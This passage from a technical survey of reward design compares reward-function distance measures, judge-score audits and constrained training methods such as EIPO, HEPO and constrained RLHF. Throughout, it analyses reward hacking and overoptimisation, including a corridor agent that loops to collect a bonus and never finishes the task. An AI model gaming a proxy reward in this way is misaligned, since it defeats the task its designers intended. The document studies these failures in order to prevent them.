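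EPIC can also expose differences that a rollout misses. Gleave and colleagues give two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. Both rewards have the same best policy when every move succeeds, so they might look equivalent in a rollout. If the floor is slippery, the best policy for one of them takes a safer route further from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27.

### DARD and STARC

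EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no single move connects. This makes the comparison valid for environments with different physics, but a learned reward has never been fitted to such transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward for that transition is likely to be meaningless, but EPIC still includes it in the average.

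Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It averages over states drawn from the model's predictions, so nearly all the transitions are possible or close to it. Harmless shaping still cancels, and the last two steps are the same as in EPIC. The results below come from a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. They use random coverage and are averaged over five runs.

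| Reward used for training | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Correct on possible moves, noise on impossible ones | 0.53 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Learned from reward values | 0.18 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.17 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the reward learned from values, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 were too close to show how much worse the preference reward would perform. Wulfe and colleagues also found DARD unsuitable where neighbouring transitions have almost the same reward, as when a robot moves in tiny steps and earns more the closer it gets to its goal, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Skalse and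 colleagues note that DARD has no regret bound.

STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances designed to have such bounds. Like DARD, it takes the environment's dynamics into account. It also replaces each reward with its expected value over next states before comparing them, which removes a difference that EPIC and DARD leave in. For example, suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. If one reward function gives 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, and another gives 0.5 in both, the action has the same expected reward under each, so every policy does equally well under both.

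In one version of STARC, the standard form of a reward is the expected value of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′), where V(s) is the return from state s under a fixed policy, such as random behaviour. STARC then divides each reward's standard form by its size and measures an ordinary distance between the two results. The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

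Skalse and colleagues prove two bounds. Suppose a designer switches from one policy to another because reward 2 rates the new one at least as highly. The loss under reward 1 is at most U × d × (the gap between the best and worst returns under reward 1), where d is the STARC distance between the rewards and U is a positive constant. This bound covers any such switch, including one between mediocre policies, whereas EPIC's original theorem covers only the best policies. They also prove that some such switch must lose at least L × d × the same gap, where L is another positive constant, so a large STARC distance means that a bad switch exists. Any other distance measure that satisfies both bounds can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

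EPIC fails to meet this standard because its bound depends on the size of the reward's values instead of the gap in return between the best and worst policies. Potential-based shaping can make the values enormous without changing that gap, so the bound may allow a loss many times larger than the gap. EPIC's advantage is that its bound holds across environments. Gleave and colleagues show that no distance can give a lower bound on regret in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment first.

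Skalse and colleagues compared the methods in randomly generated environments with 32 states and 4 actions, measuring how well each distance tracked regret over 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC with the same type of norm. These correlations depended heavily on the details of the calculation. With other norms, STARC reached 0.873, while a variant of EPIC fell to 0.052.

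Estimating STARC was harder in a continuous environment. On a simulated arm, the distance between the true reward and a harmlessly shaped copy should have been 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.26 for a reward with a second, false target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. These estimates are in the right order, so they can rank candidates, but they are too inaccurate to use in the regret bound, whose constants are also unknown in most applications.

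### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compare one reward function with another, so they need the original in a form that a program can compute. Often the designer has only a domain expert who can say which behaviour is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced a measure for this case, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the record of one run: the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. The expert ranks pairs of trajectories, the program ranks the same pairs by their return under the proposed reward, and the coefficient measures how far the two agree:

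(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Kendall's tau-b measures how closely the reward's ranking matches the expert's. It equals (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)), where P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X is the number that only the reward ties, and Y is the number that only the expert ties. With 8 agreements and 2 disagreements in 10 pairs, tau-b is 6/10 = 0.6. If the reward also tied two further pairs that the expert had ranked, it would fall to 6/√(12 × 10), or about 0.55.

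Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the coefficient in tasks that never end, if the two sides of every comparison have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, a designer could reverse a comparison by giving one starting state a high potential.

A driving example by Muslimani and colleagues shows that the coefficient ignores how much a disagreement matters. A reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car. Most people would rank them the other way. The reward agrees with most people on the other five of the six comparisons, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The formula gives the one disagreement, over whether a 10% risk of crashing is acceptable, the same weight as any other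 pair.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid world in which an agent has to find food and water, and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions. Each participant did this with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient as well, and with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better than agents trained on the other.

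Participants chose correctly 65% of the time from the reward functions alone, 93% with the coefficient and 95% with the plot added. They rated the workload 1.96 on a seven-point scale with the coefficient, down from 3.19 without it. They also took about half as long with the coefficient, but that difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to produce the ranking.

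The improvement is large, but the test conditions favoured the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it contained no human error. Participants only had to choose between two finished rewards, and the coefficient practically indicated which was better. The study mainly shows that the coefficient identified the better reward in these pairs. That would still be useful for screening many candidates, including rewards written by language models (covered in a later section).

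### From a score to a training loss

A follow-up by Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task. Eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers had compared 148 pairs of video clips by hand, and participants could watch 15 of these pairs. All participants saw the returns of both trajectories in each pair, updated whenever they changed the weights. Six also saw the coefficient.

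Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. In the group without the coefficient, the average and standard error are both 0.20, which for five people implies that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had worked, the average would have doubled. The work was laborious for both groups, which made an average of 44 adjustments with the coefficient and 50 without it.

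Muslimani and colleagues therefore turned the coefficient into a loss function, Soft-TAC, for training a reward model. Counting agreements gives a network no gradient to follow, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every ranking as it was. Soft-TAC replaces the count with a smooth curve. For each pair it computes

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the predicted returns, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a larger α makes it more like a step. Training maximises the average over all pairs.

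The standard alternative to Soft-TAC is cross-entropy loss, which penalises a pair more heavily the more confidently the model gets it wrong. Soft-TAC's penalty levels off, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong has almost no influence on training. This helps when the label is a mistake, but it could do harm when the label is correct and records something rare, such as the only crash in the data.

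In Lunar Lander, agents trained on Soft-TAC rewards landed on the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for cross-entropy, with ten runs each. This difference and those on two other standard tasks were not statistically significant. The clearest gain came in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the only weight to learn was for progress along the track. Soft-TAC set it to 7.0 and cross-entropy to 0.5, and the resulting agents averaged 270.7 and 277.7 seconds per lap, respectively. The cross-entropy weight had stalled because the pairs it misclassified counteracted the rest.

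When the coefficient is the training objective, as in Soft-TAC, a high value on the training pairs isn't independent evidence that the reward is right. The designer needs to check the reward on other pairs, preferably of behaviour that the training pairs didn't contain.

### How often two rewards agree completely

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward unhackable if no change of policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return. As Skalse and colleagues restate their theorem, this holds only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, or if at least one of them rates all policies equally.

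A policy's return is the reward weighted by its occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy visits each state and action. Each reward therefore defines a direction in which returns rise fastest. If the two directions differ and the agent can adjust its visits slightly in every possible way, some adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. This is avoided only if the directions coincide or one reward favours no direction.

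The argument holds only for a continuous range of policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities. If the agent can choose only from a short list of policies, two different rewards may well agree on all of them.

A bonus can be hackable in this sense even if it leaves the best policy unchanged, as with the bonus of 0.1 for entering state 2 of the corridor. For example, one agent might waste two steps at the start and then walk to the goal, while another steps in and out of state 2 twice on the way.

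| Policy | Original return | Return with a bonus of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 0.656 | 0.746 |
| Waste two steps at the start | 0.531 | 0.604 |
| Loop through state 2 twice | 0.430 | 0.652 |

The shaped reward reverses the ranking of the last two policies. An agent that moved from the second policy to the third would raise its shaped return and lower its original one, although further training could still lead it to the best policy. So the theorem rules out perfect agreement for almost every proxy, but it doesn't show that the disagreements are large or that training will encounter them. A distance between the reward functions can help assess how large the disagreements are, but whether training encounters them depends on which policies the optimiser reaches.

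### Errors that the data seldom reach

Every score in this section depends on the behaviour used to compute it. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this. It equals the true reward in their maze except near one out-of-the-way state, where it gives a larger reward than the goal does. Under random behaviour, which rarely reaches that state, the EPIC distance between Mirage and the true reward was 0.017, smaller than for any of the learned rewards. Under an expert's behaviour it was 0.00005. Yet policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4, about as bad as policies trained on the worst learned reward. The distance rose to 0.397 when the coverage mixed random and expert behaviour, which together reached more of the maze.

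A reward model can also have a low average test error and still be badly wrong in the situations a policy trained on it reaches. Suppose the model is right except in one situation that makes up a thousandth of its test data, where it overrates the reward by 5. Its average error is only 0.005, but a policy trained on it can learn to reach that situation and stay there, so that its reward is overrated by 5 at every step. EPIC's regret bound accounts for this through the constant K, which would be about 1,000 for such a policy, making the bound a thousand times looser than if K were 1.

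Fluri and colleagues give a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If a data distribution covers every transition, a low enough expected error on it guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret, so a test error of 1% doesn't by itself show that a reward model is safe to optimise. They find similar problems when training penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the policy from before training on the learned reward.

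Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling as many plausible transitions as possible while leaving out impossible ones. Muslimani and colleagues similarly suggest collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards. In their grid world, scores from 12 such trajectories correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Both approaches are good practice, but nobody can confirm in advance that the sample includes whatever a stronger optimiser will find.

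### Agreement across prompts and within them

For language models, the usual check is to correlate a judge's scores for many responses with reference scores, where the judge is another language model or a reward model. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examined how well this correlation reflects the judge's ability to pick the best answer to a given prompt. Its main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5, the judge, scored every answer from 0 to 100.

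| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation over all answers | 0.47 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 |
| Pairs of answers with tied scores | 67% |
| Prompts where the judge picked the best answer | 31.6% |
| Share of the possible gain recovered | 21.0% |

The last row shows the judge's score on a scale where a random pick recovers 0% and perfect selection recovers 100%. A random pick would find the best of four answers about 25% of the time, so the judge's 31.6% is a small improvement.

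The overall correlation is higher because some prompts get better answers than others from every model. These differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. A judge can follow these differences closely and still choose poorly between answers to the same prompt.

Adding a fixed amount to the score of every answer to a prompt is another case of harmless shaping, because the prompt is the starting state of a language-model episode and the addition doesn't change how its answers rank. Gleave and colleagues described the same problem in 2020. If two rewards share a large potential that varies between starting states, the correlation between their total returns approaches 1, however much the rewards disagree. Landesberg removed this effect by subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the correlation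 within prompts.

The choice of answers can also inflate the results. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%, although the judge was no better at telling the similar answers apart. Recalibrating judges' scores also raised overall correlation, by about 23% on average, but left recovery almost unchanged.

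In a separate test of five judges on 500 prompts, every judge's correlation was higher over all answers than within prompts, but the judges differed widely. GPT-5.2 had a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and recovered 69% of the possible gain, while Llama-3.3-70B had a correlation of 0.23 and recovered 19%. The problem therefore lies more in using correlation over all answers as the check than in language-model judges in general.

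Asking the judge to compare two answers directly, instead of scoring each alone, reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, though the sample included 500 easy pairs. In a stricter test with four answers and a fixed budget, full pairwise comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

Landesberg's reference scores are themselves a proxy for quality, and the experiments only selected among existing answers, without training a policy. Many training methods learn from differences between answers to the same prompt, so a weak signal about those differences should slow learning or make it noisier, but the audit did not measure this. Recovery and within-prompt correlation are the more relevant figures for a designer who plans to optimise against a judge, when measured on answers about as similar as those the policy will produce.

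## Constraints that keep shaping terms subordinate to the original reward

Constrained training measures the original reward while the policy learns, and reduces the weight of the shaping terms whenever that reward falls too low. It measures the reward during training because comparing the two reward functions beforehand does not show which policies the optimiser will reach. A program must be able to compute the original reward throughout training, but the reward does not have to be dense enough to learn from on its own.

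### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

The most common way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum, J(π) + λH(π). Here J(π) is the expected return of policy π under the original reward, H(π) is its expected return from the shaping terms, and λ is a weight the designer picks. The shaping hardly helps if λ is too small, but if λ is too large, the agent may collect the shaping reward and neglect the task.

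In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 for entering state 2, walking to the goal gives J = 0.656 and H = 0.18, while looping gives J = 0 and H = 0.947. Walking scores higher only if λ is below 0.855. If the designer raises the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, this limit falls to about 0.10. A safe weight can therefore become harmful when another setting, such as the discount factor, changes.

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) tested several weights for an exploration bonus on Atari games and found none that consistently helped. A weight that made the bonus about as large as the game's own reward greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge. The right weight was also hard to guess, since James Bond counts as an easy game to explore, yet a large bonus worked better there than a small one. The best weight can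 also change within a run, because an agent needs to explore more before it has found the task reward than afterwards.

### How a multiplier adjusts the weight

With the Lagrangian method, the designer chooses a requirement instead of a weight. Suppose the aim is to make J + H as large as possible while keeping J at or above some threshold c. The method adds the requirement to the objective, multiplied by a number α (alpha) called the Lagrange multiplier:

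J(π) + H(π) + α(J(π) − c)

Training alternates between two updates. One changes the policy to increase this objective. The other changes the multiplier:

α ← max(0, α − η(J(π) − c))

where η (eta) is a small step size. While J is below c, the bracket is negative and α rises. Once J is above c, α falls again, though never below zero.

The threshold c does not depend on the policy, so in effect the policy trains on the reward (1 + α)r + h at each step, where r is the original reward and h is the shaping term. Only the relative weight of r and h matters, so this is the same weighted sum as before, with λ = 1/(1 + α), except that measured constraint violations now determine λ.

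The alternation can fail to settle. Suppose the designer of the corridor requires J ≥ 0.5. Walking earns 0.656, so α falls. When α drops below 0.17, λ rises above 0.855 and looping earns more than walking. The agent switches to the loop, J drops to 0, and α climbs again. Averaged over many cycles, the policy may be right, with the agent walking in about 76% of episodes and looping in the rest. But the designer keeps the policy from the last step of training, which could always loop. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this problem for language models with a version of the method meant to make the final policy converge, not just the average.

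### A learned weight for every state and action

A single λ treats the whole shaping term alike, although a bonus may help in one part of a task and mislead in another. In 2020, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, proposed learning a separate weight for every state and action. The policy trains on

r(s, a) + z(s, a) f(s, a)

where f is the designer's shaping term and z is the learned weight, which can be zero or negative.

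This is a bilevel optimisation, where one optimisation problem contains another. The inner problem is to find the policy that earns the most modified reward for a given z. The outer problem is to choose z so that this policy earns the most original reward. The outer problem is harder because z affects the original return only through the policy, so the program has to estimate how changing a weight would change the policy.

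Hu and colleagues offer three ways to make this estimate. The first gives the weights to the policy network as an extra input, so that the program can differentiate the policy with respect to them. The second calculates how different weights would have changed the most recent policy update. The third extends that calculation back through earlier updates, since those also depended on the weights. The more accurate methods need more computation.

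One test was a pole-balancing task with an original reward of −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. The shaping term adds 0.1 for each push in the direction the pole leans. Other tests used simulated robots and harmful shaping terms. Hu and colleagues report that their methods used helpful terms, ignored unhelpful ones, and in some tests turned harmful terms into helpful ones.

Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners*, object that the bilevel method needs a useful shaping reward to start from. A weight can reverse a bad bonus, but it can't create a bonus where f is zero, because z × f is also zero there. In the corridor, f rewards the agent only for entering state 2, so no choice of weights can add a reward for moving on to state 3 or 4.

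Another weakness is that the weights have to improve before the agent settles into the loop. The outer gradient depends on the original return that follows each action, and once the agent has settled, this return is zero in every sample. The estimated gradient is then zero, so the bonus keeps its weight.

Mguni and colleagues replace the designer's shaping term with a second learning agent, the Shaper, which chooses where to add shaping rewards and how large to make them. It receives a fixed penalty each time it switches shaping on, which gives it an incentive to do so only where shaping helps. Its rewards telescope like those of potential-based shaping, and Mguni and colleagues prove that they leave the best policy unchanged.

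### Taking the threshold from a second policy

Designers seldom know what value of J to require. Two related methods solve this by training a second policy alongside the main one and using that policy's return under the original reward as the threshold.

Chen and colleagues' Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO) requires the main policy, which trains on both rewards, to earn as much original reward as the best policy for the original reward alone. Nobody knows that best return in advance, so EIPO estimates it with a second policy trained only on the original reward. One policy collects experience while the other learns from it, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving. The constraint's multiplier changes only after a phase in which the main policy learned.

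Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, chose a different second policy for Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization (HEPO). They call the designer's dense reward the heuristic, and require the main policy to earn at least as much original reward as a policy trained on the heuristic alone:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

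Their reason is that policies trained only on the original reward often do very badly on complex robot tasks, so doing no worse than them is a weak requirement.

HEPO runs both policies in every round, and each collects half of the trajectories. Both learn from all the trajectories, so they need no more experience together than a single policy would. The heuristic policy trains on h, and the main policy trains on (1 + α)r + h. When a policy learns from the other's actions, HEPO multiplies each action's contribution by the learning policy's probability of taking it divided by the other policy's probability. For example, if the heuristic policy took an action with probability 0.3 and the main policy would take it with probability 0.6, the action counts double in the main policy's training.

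The multiplier update is

α ← α − (η/2)(A₁ − A₂)

A₁ is the average advantage, in original reward, of the main policy's actions over what the heuristic policy would earn from the same states. A₂ is the same quantity with the policies swapped. Both A₁ and −A₂ estimate J(π) − J(π_H), and averaging them uses all the data. If the reward is 1 for success, and the main policy succeeds in 50% of episodes and the heuristic policy in 60%, the difference is −0.1, so a step size of 0.01 raises α by 0.001. In practice, large swings in the estimates made this rule unstable, so Lee and colleagues used the median of the last eight estimates and smoothed the updates further.

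### EIPO and HEPO in the corridor

The two stated objectives give very different results in the corridor. The figures below are calculated rather than measured in training, on the assumption that the second policy has already learned the best behaviour for its own reward.

| Objective | Requirement on J | Walk to state 5 | Loop for ever | Best permitted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J + H | None | Scores 0.836 | Scores 0.947 | Loop |
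| EIPO | At least 0.656 | Permitted | Ruled out | Walk |
| HEPO | At least 0 | Permitted | Permitted | Loop |

Under EIPO, the second policy walks to the goal and earns 0.656, so a main policy that loops violates the constraint. The multiplier α then rises past 0.17, the point at which (1 + α) × 0.656 + 0.18 exceeds 0.947. This shrinks the bonus, relative to the goal reward, from 0.2 to 0.171, the same threshold as in the first analysis of the corridor. At a discount of 0.99, α would have to rise to about 9, which it would do without any change by the designer.

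Under HEPO, the second policy trains only on the bonus, so it loops and never reaches the goal. The main policy then only has to earn at least zero original reward, and it can do that by looping too. The multiplier starts at zero and stays there, so HEPO does not protect against looping in this case.

This weakness extends beyond the corridor to any pair of rewards. Suppose π maximises J + H exactly and π_H maximises H. Then J(π) + H(π) is at least J(π_H) + H(π_H). H(π_H) is at least H(π), so J(π) must be at least J(π_H). Any exact maximiser of the sum therefore already satisfies HEPO's constraint. The constraint can make a difference only when training hasn't found the maximiser, for example because it is stuck on a mediocre policy. That is common in deep reinforcement learning, so the constraint may still be useful, but it doesn't correct a sum whose maximiser is a bad policy.

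EIPO's protection depends on the policy trained on the original reward alone. In a corridor a hundred steps long, that policy may take a very long time to find the goal. Until it does, its return is zero, so looping also meets EIPO's constraint. EIPO therefore protects best where the original reward is easy to learn from, which is also where shaping is least needed. A designer could impose both constraints by training a third policy, but in the long corridor neither would help at first.

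### Results on games and robots

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games. The exploration bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed, random network. They compared methods by the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another on the same game, averaged over games. Two identical methods would score 0.50.

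Adding the bonus with one fixed weight scored 0.49 against training on the game reward alone, so on average it made no difference. EIPO scored 0.65 in the same comparison (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and 0.59 against a version that faded the bonus out on a fixed schedule. A method that kept its two policies similar but had no constraint on the original reward did no better than a fixed weight with normalised game rewards, which suggests that the constraint produced part of EIPO's gain.

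The multiplier α changed much as hoped. In a small navigation task, it fell for the first half million steps while the agent explored, levelled off when the agent found the task reward, and rose after about a million steps. In most Atari games α rose over time, but in Carnival it fell near the end of training, just as the score jumped. A schedule that always reduces exploration would not have allowed this late fall.

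EIPO did not clearly improve on the fixed-weight bonus in the games that need exploration most. Its average normalised score there was 436, against 427 for the best fixed-weight version, and both confidence intervals ran from around 100 to more than 850. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that either that bonus was worse or the starting value and step size of α need tuning for each bonus. If the second explanation is right, EIPO does not fully remove the tuning involved in choosing λ.

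Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from IsaacGym, a physics simulator with walking robots, small helicopters and robotic arms, and on 20 tasks for a pair of robotic hands. Both benchmarks come with carefully engineered heuristic rewards. In the Ant task, the original reward is how far a four-legged robot travels. The heuristic reward combines this progress with bonuses for staying upright and facing the right way, and penalties for energy use. Heuristics like this already produce fairly good policies, so HEPO's constraint is harder to meet here than in the corridor.

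Lee and colleagues trained each method five times per task and compared returns under the original reward. HEPO had the highest average over the middle half of the runs, and a 62% probability of beating the heuristic-only policy. Policies trained on the original reward alone did worse than the heuristic-only ones. EIPO did better than training on the original reward alone, but neither EIPO nor HuRL, which adjusts the heuristic's weight on a schedule, beat the heuristic-only policy.

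The plain sum J + H did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, even though it includes the original reward. The inequality above would have ruled this out if training had found the exact maximisers. So the constraint was probably correcting for incomplete optimisation, and the weight λ was part of the problem. Lee and colleagues chose λ = 1 after trying several values on three tasks. On those tasks the plain sum was sensitive to λ, while HEPO did well over a wide range of values.

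Potential-based shaping did no better than the original reward alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that its guarantee rarely holds in practice, but the guarantee covers only the ranking of policies, not how well training goes. They also used the heuristic reward as the potential. A heuristic reward scores one step, whereas a good potential estimates the return still to come, so this test is weak evidence about potentials designed for the purpose.

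Two further experiments each changed one part of HEPO. Taking the threshold from a policy trained on the original reward, as EIPO does, made the results notably worse, sometimes worse than using the heuristic alone. Having the two policies take turns collecting data also hurt performance. Lee and colleagues think this was because data from only one policy differed too much from what the other would do, which made the probability corrections unreliable.

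### Rewards written by non-experts

Safeguards are more useful for a first-draft heuristic reward than for a polished one, so Lee and colleagues asked twelve graduate students with varying experience to write heuristic rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Within a short time, each student wrote a reward, trained a policy, watched videos of the result and revised the reward. Half of the students used HEPO and half used PPO, a standard training algorithm. Lee and colleagues then trained policies with several methods on all twelve final rewards.

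In the table, a return of 1 means doing as well on the original reward as a policy trained on the benchmark's own heuristic.

| Method | Return, average of the middle half of runs | Probability of beating heuristic only |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic only | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| HuRL | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 0.73 |

HEPO did significantly better than the heuristic alone on nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the rewards contained ordinary mistakes. One student set the penalty on the arm's actions to 1 where the benchmark used 7.5. Two others got the sign of the distance term wrong, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

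This is the most practical evidence for HEPO, but the published comparison for these twelve rewards omits training on the plain sum of the original reward and the heuristic, J + H. HEPO trains on both rewards, while the heuristic-only policy trains on the heuristic alone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of simply including the original reward. The evidence also comes from only one task. Across the twelve rewards, the average returns of HEPO and the heuristic-only policy had a correlation of 0.9, so a better heuristic still mattered a great deal.

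Lee and colleagues acknowledge that HEPO is not guaranteed to reach the best policy. They also note that training two policies could take too much memory for large language models.

### Holding reward models within their useful range

Language models usually have no original reward that a program can compute during training, so the constraint has to apply to the reward models. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) considers a reward made of several simpler reward models, each scoring a different aspect of the text. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on a reward model of human preferences.

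Moskovitz and colleagues look for the score at which overoptimisation begins for each reward component, and constrain the policy from exceeding it. Lagrange multipliers weight the components, and these weights change during training. This method sets upper limits on the proxy rewards, whereas EIPO and HEPO set a minimum for the original reward.

Suppose a reward has two components, a relevance score that is useful up to 5 and a brevity score that is useful up to 3. With equal fixed weights, a policy that scores 9 on relevance and 1 on brevity beats one that scores 5 and 3, although its relevance score is well past the useful range. Under the constraints, relevance loses its weight when it reaches 5, and the policy can then improve only by raising its brevity score.

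*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to find such a threshold for its baseline, which applies the method to a single reward model. The researchers trained policies to maximise the reward model with no penalty for leaving the reference policy, and plotted the proxy scores against those of a gold model. They repeated this several times and took the most conservative threshold. In the final run, they trained the policy to reach this score while staying close to the reference policy.

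Finding the threshold this way requires several training runs, and a gold score for each, before the real run begins. A designer who later adds or replaces one component may have to measure the others again, because Moskovitz and colleagues found that the correlation between components significantly affects where their useful ranges end. They also propose a search that finds the thresholds within a single run, but it still needs some measure of quality apart from the reward models, because a proxy's own score doesn't show where it stops being useful.

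Learning the multipliers can be difficult. *L3Ms* (2024) compared Moskovitz and colleagues' method with a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as a score approaches its threshold. The earlier method's learned multipliers were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, and it kept an extra copy of a model in memory. The barrier sets the weight on a constraint from the score's distance to the threshold, so halving the distance doubles the weight, and no multiplier has to be learned. In tests with helpfulness and harmlessness scores, models trained with the barrier met their constraints and predicted the task's text better than those trained with learned multipliers.

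A related use of constraints is to maximize the score from one reward model while limiting the score from another. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a language model to be helpful while keeping a separate harmfulness score, the cost, below a threshold. It alternates between updating the language model and the multiplier on the cost, using a moving average of recent costs for the multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots a similar multiplier during training, which rose while the cost was above the threshold and fell once the cost was below it.

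### Fixed penalties and constraints on the same task

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) compares fixed penalties with constraints for tutoring software that is rewarded for keeping students engaged, which may not help them learn. Three costs measure too little progress, too little mental effort, and engagement without learning. The fixed-penalty version subtracts fixed multiples of costs from the reward. The constrained version, MC-CPO, gives each cost a budget and a multiplier.

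In the smallest test, the software chooses once between an action that earns an engagement reward of 1 with a constraint cost of 1, and a teaching action that earns 0.6 with no cost. Without constraints, the policy took the first action 99.9% of the time, while MC-CPO took it 0.04% of the time and earned 0.600. Because the rewards differ by 0.4, any fixed penalty above 0.4 would also have made teaching the better choice, but with the multiplier nobody has to work out that threshold. In a longer test with five concepts, MC-CPO lowered the probability of the non-teaching action from 93% to 30%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across runs.

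The largest simulation had 25 concepts and a neural-network policy. MC-CPO met all three budgets in eight of ten runs, and the fixed-penalty policies met none in any run. The comparison has serious problems as evidence for constraints. During training, MC-CPO also blocks lessons whose prerequisites the student hasn't mastered, so the constraints may not explain the difference.

The fixed-penalty results are also odd, because they match the results without a penalty in every reported digit, including the spread across runs, even though the penalty's weight varied from 0.05 to 5. Olukola and Rahimi explain that students' progress at each step was too small for the penalty to have much effect. If so, the experiment shows that this penalty was ineffective but provides little evidence about penalties in general.

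Olukola and Rahimi also built two environments from records of real students, though no student used the trained policies. In one, the results without constraints match those of the 15-concept simulation digit for digit, and the paper doesn't explain why. In the other, based on the Taiwanese platform Junyi Academy, MC-CPO raised the simulated students' average gain in mastery by 18%, but none of its ten runs met all three budgets. The budgets were loose. Each was 90% of the cost without constraints, with a tolerance of 10%, so lowering every cost by 1% would have been enough.

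### Choosing the threshold

Constraints may only replace one specification problem with another, since the designer must pick a threshold instead of λ and may know as little about one as about the other. For a given multiplier, the constrained method trains on the same weighted sum, so it is no better at finding good compromises between the rewards. Its advantage has to come from thresholds that are easier to choose, or from adjusting the weight during training.

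Thresholds are easier to choose when they are in meaningful units. A warehouse manager can decide that a robot must reach the loading dock in 95% of attempts without knowing its shaping terms. The requirement also stays the same if an engineer doubles a bonus, whereas λ would have to change. EIPO and HEPO take the threshold from a second policy, but the designer still has to choose that policy. In the corridor, that choice decided whether the agent finished the task.

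The objection is stronger for language models, because scores from a cost model have no natural unit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* used a cost threshold of 1.495. Raising the threshold made the model more helpful and less harmless, and the researchers picked a value that gave a good trade-off between the two, much as they would have tuned a weight. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also leaves the safety threshold to the user.

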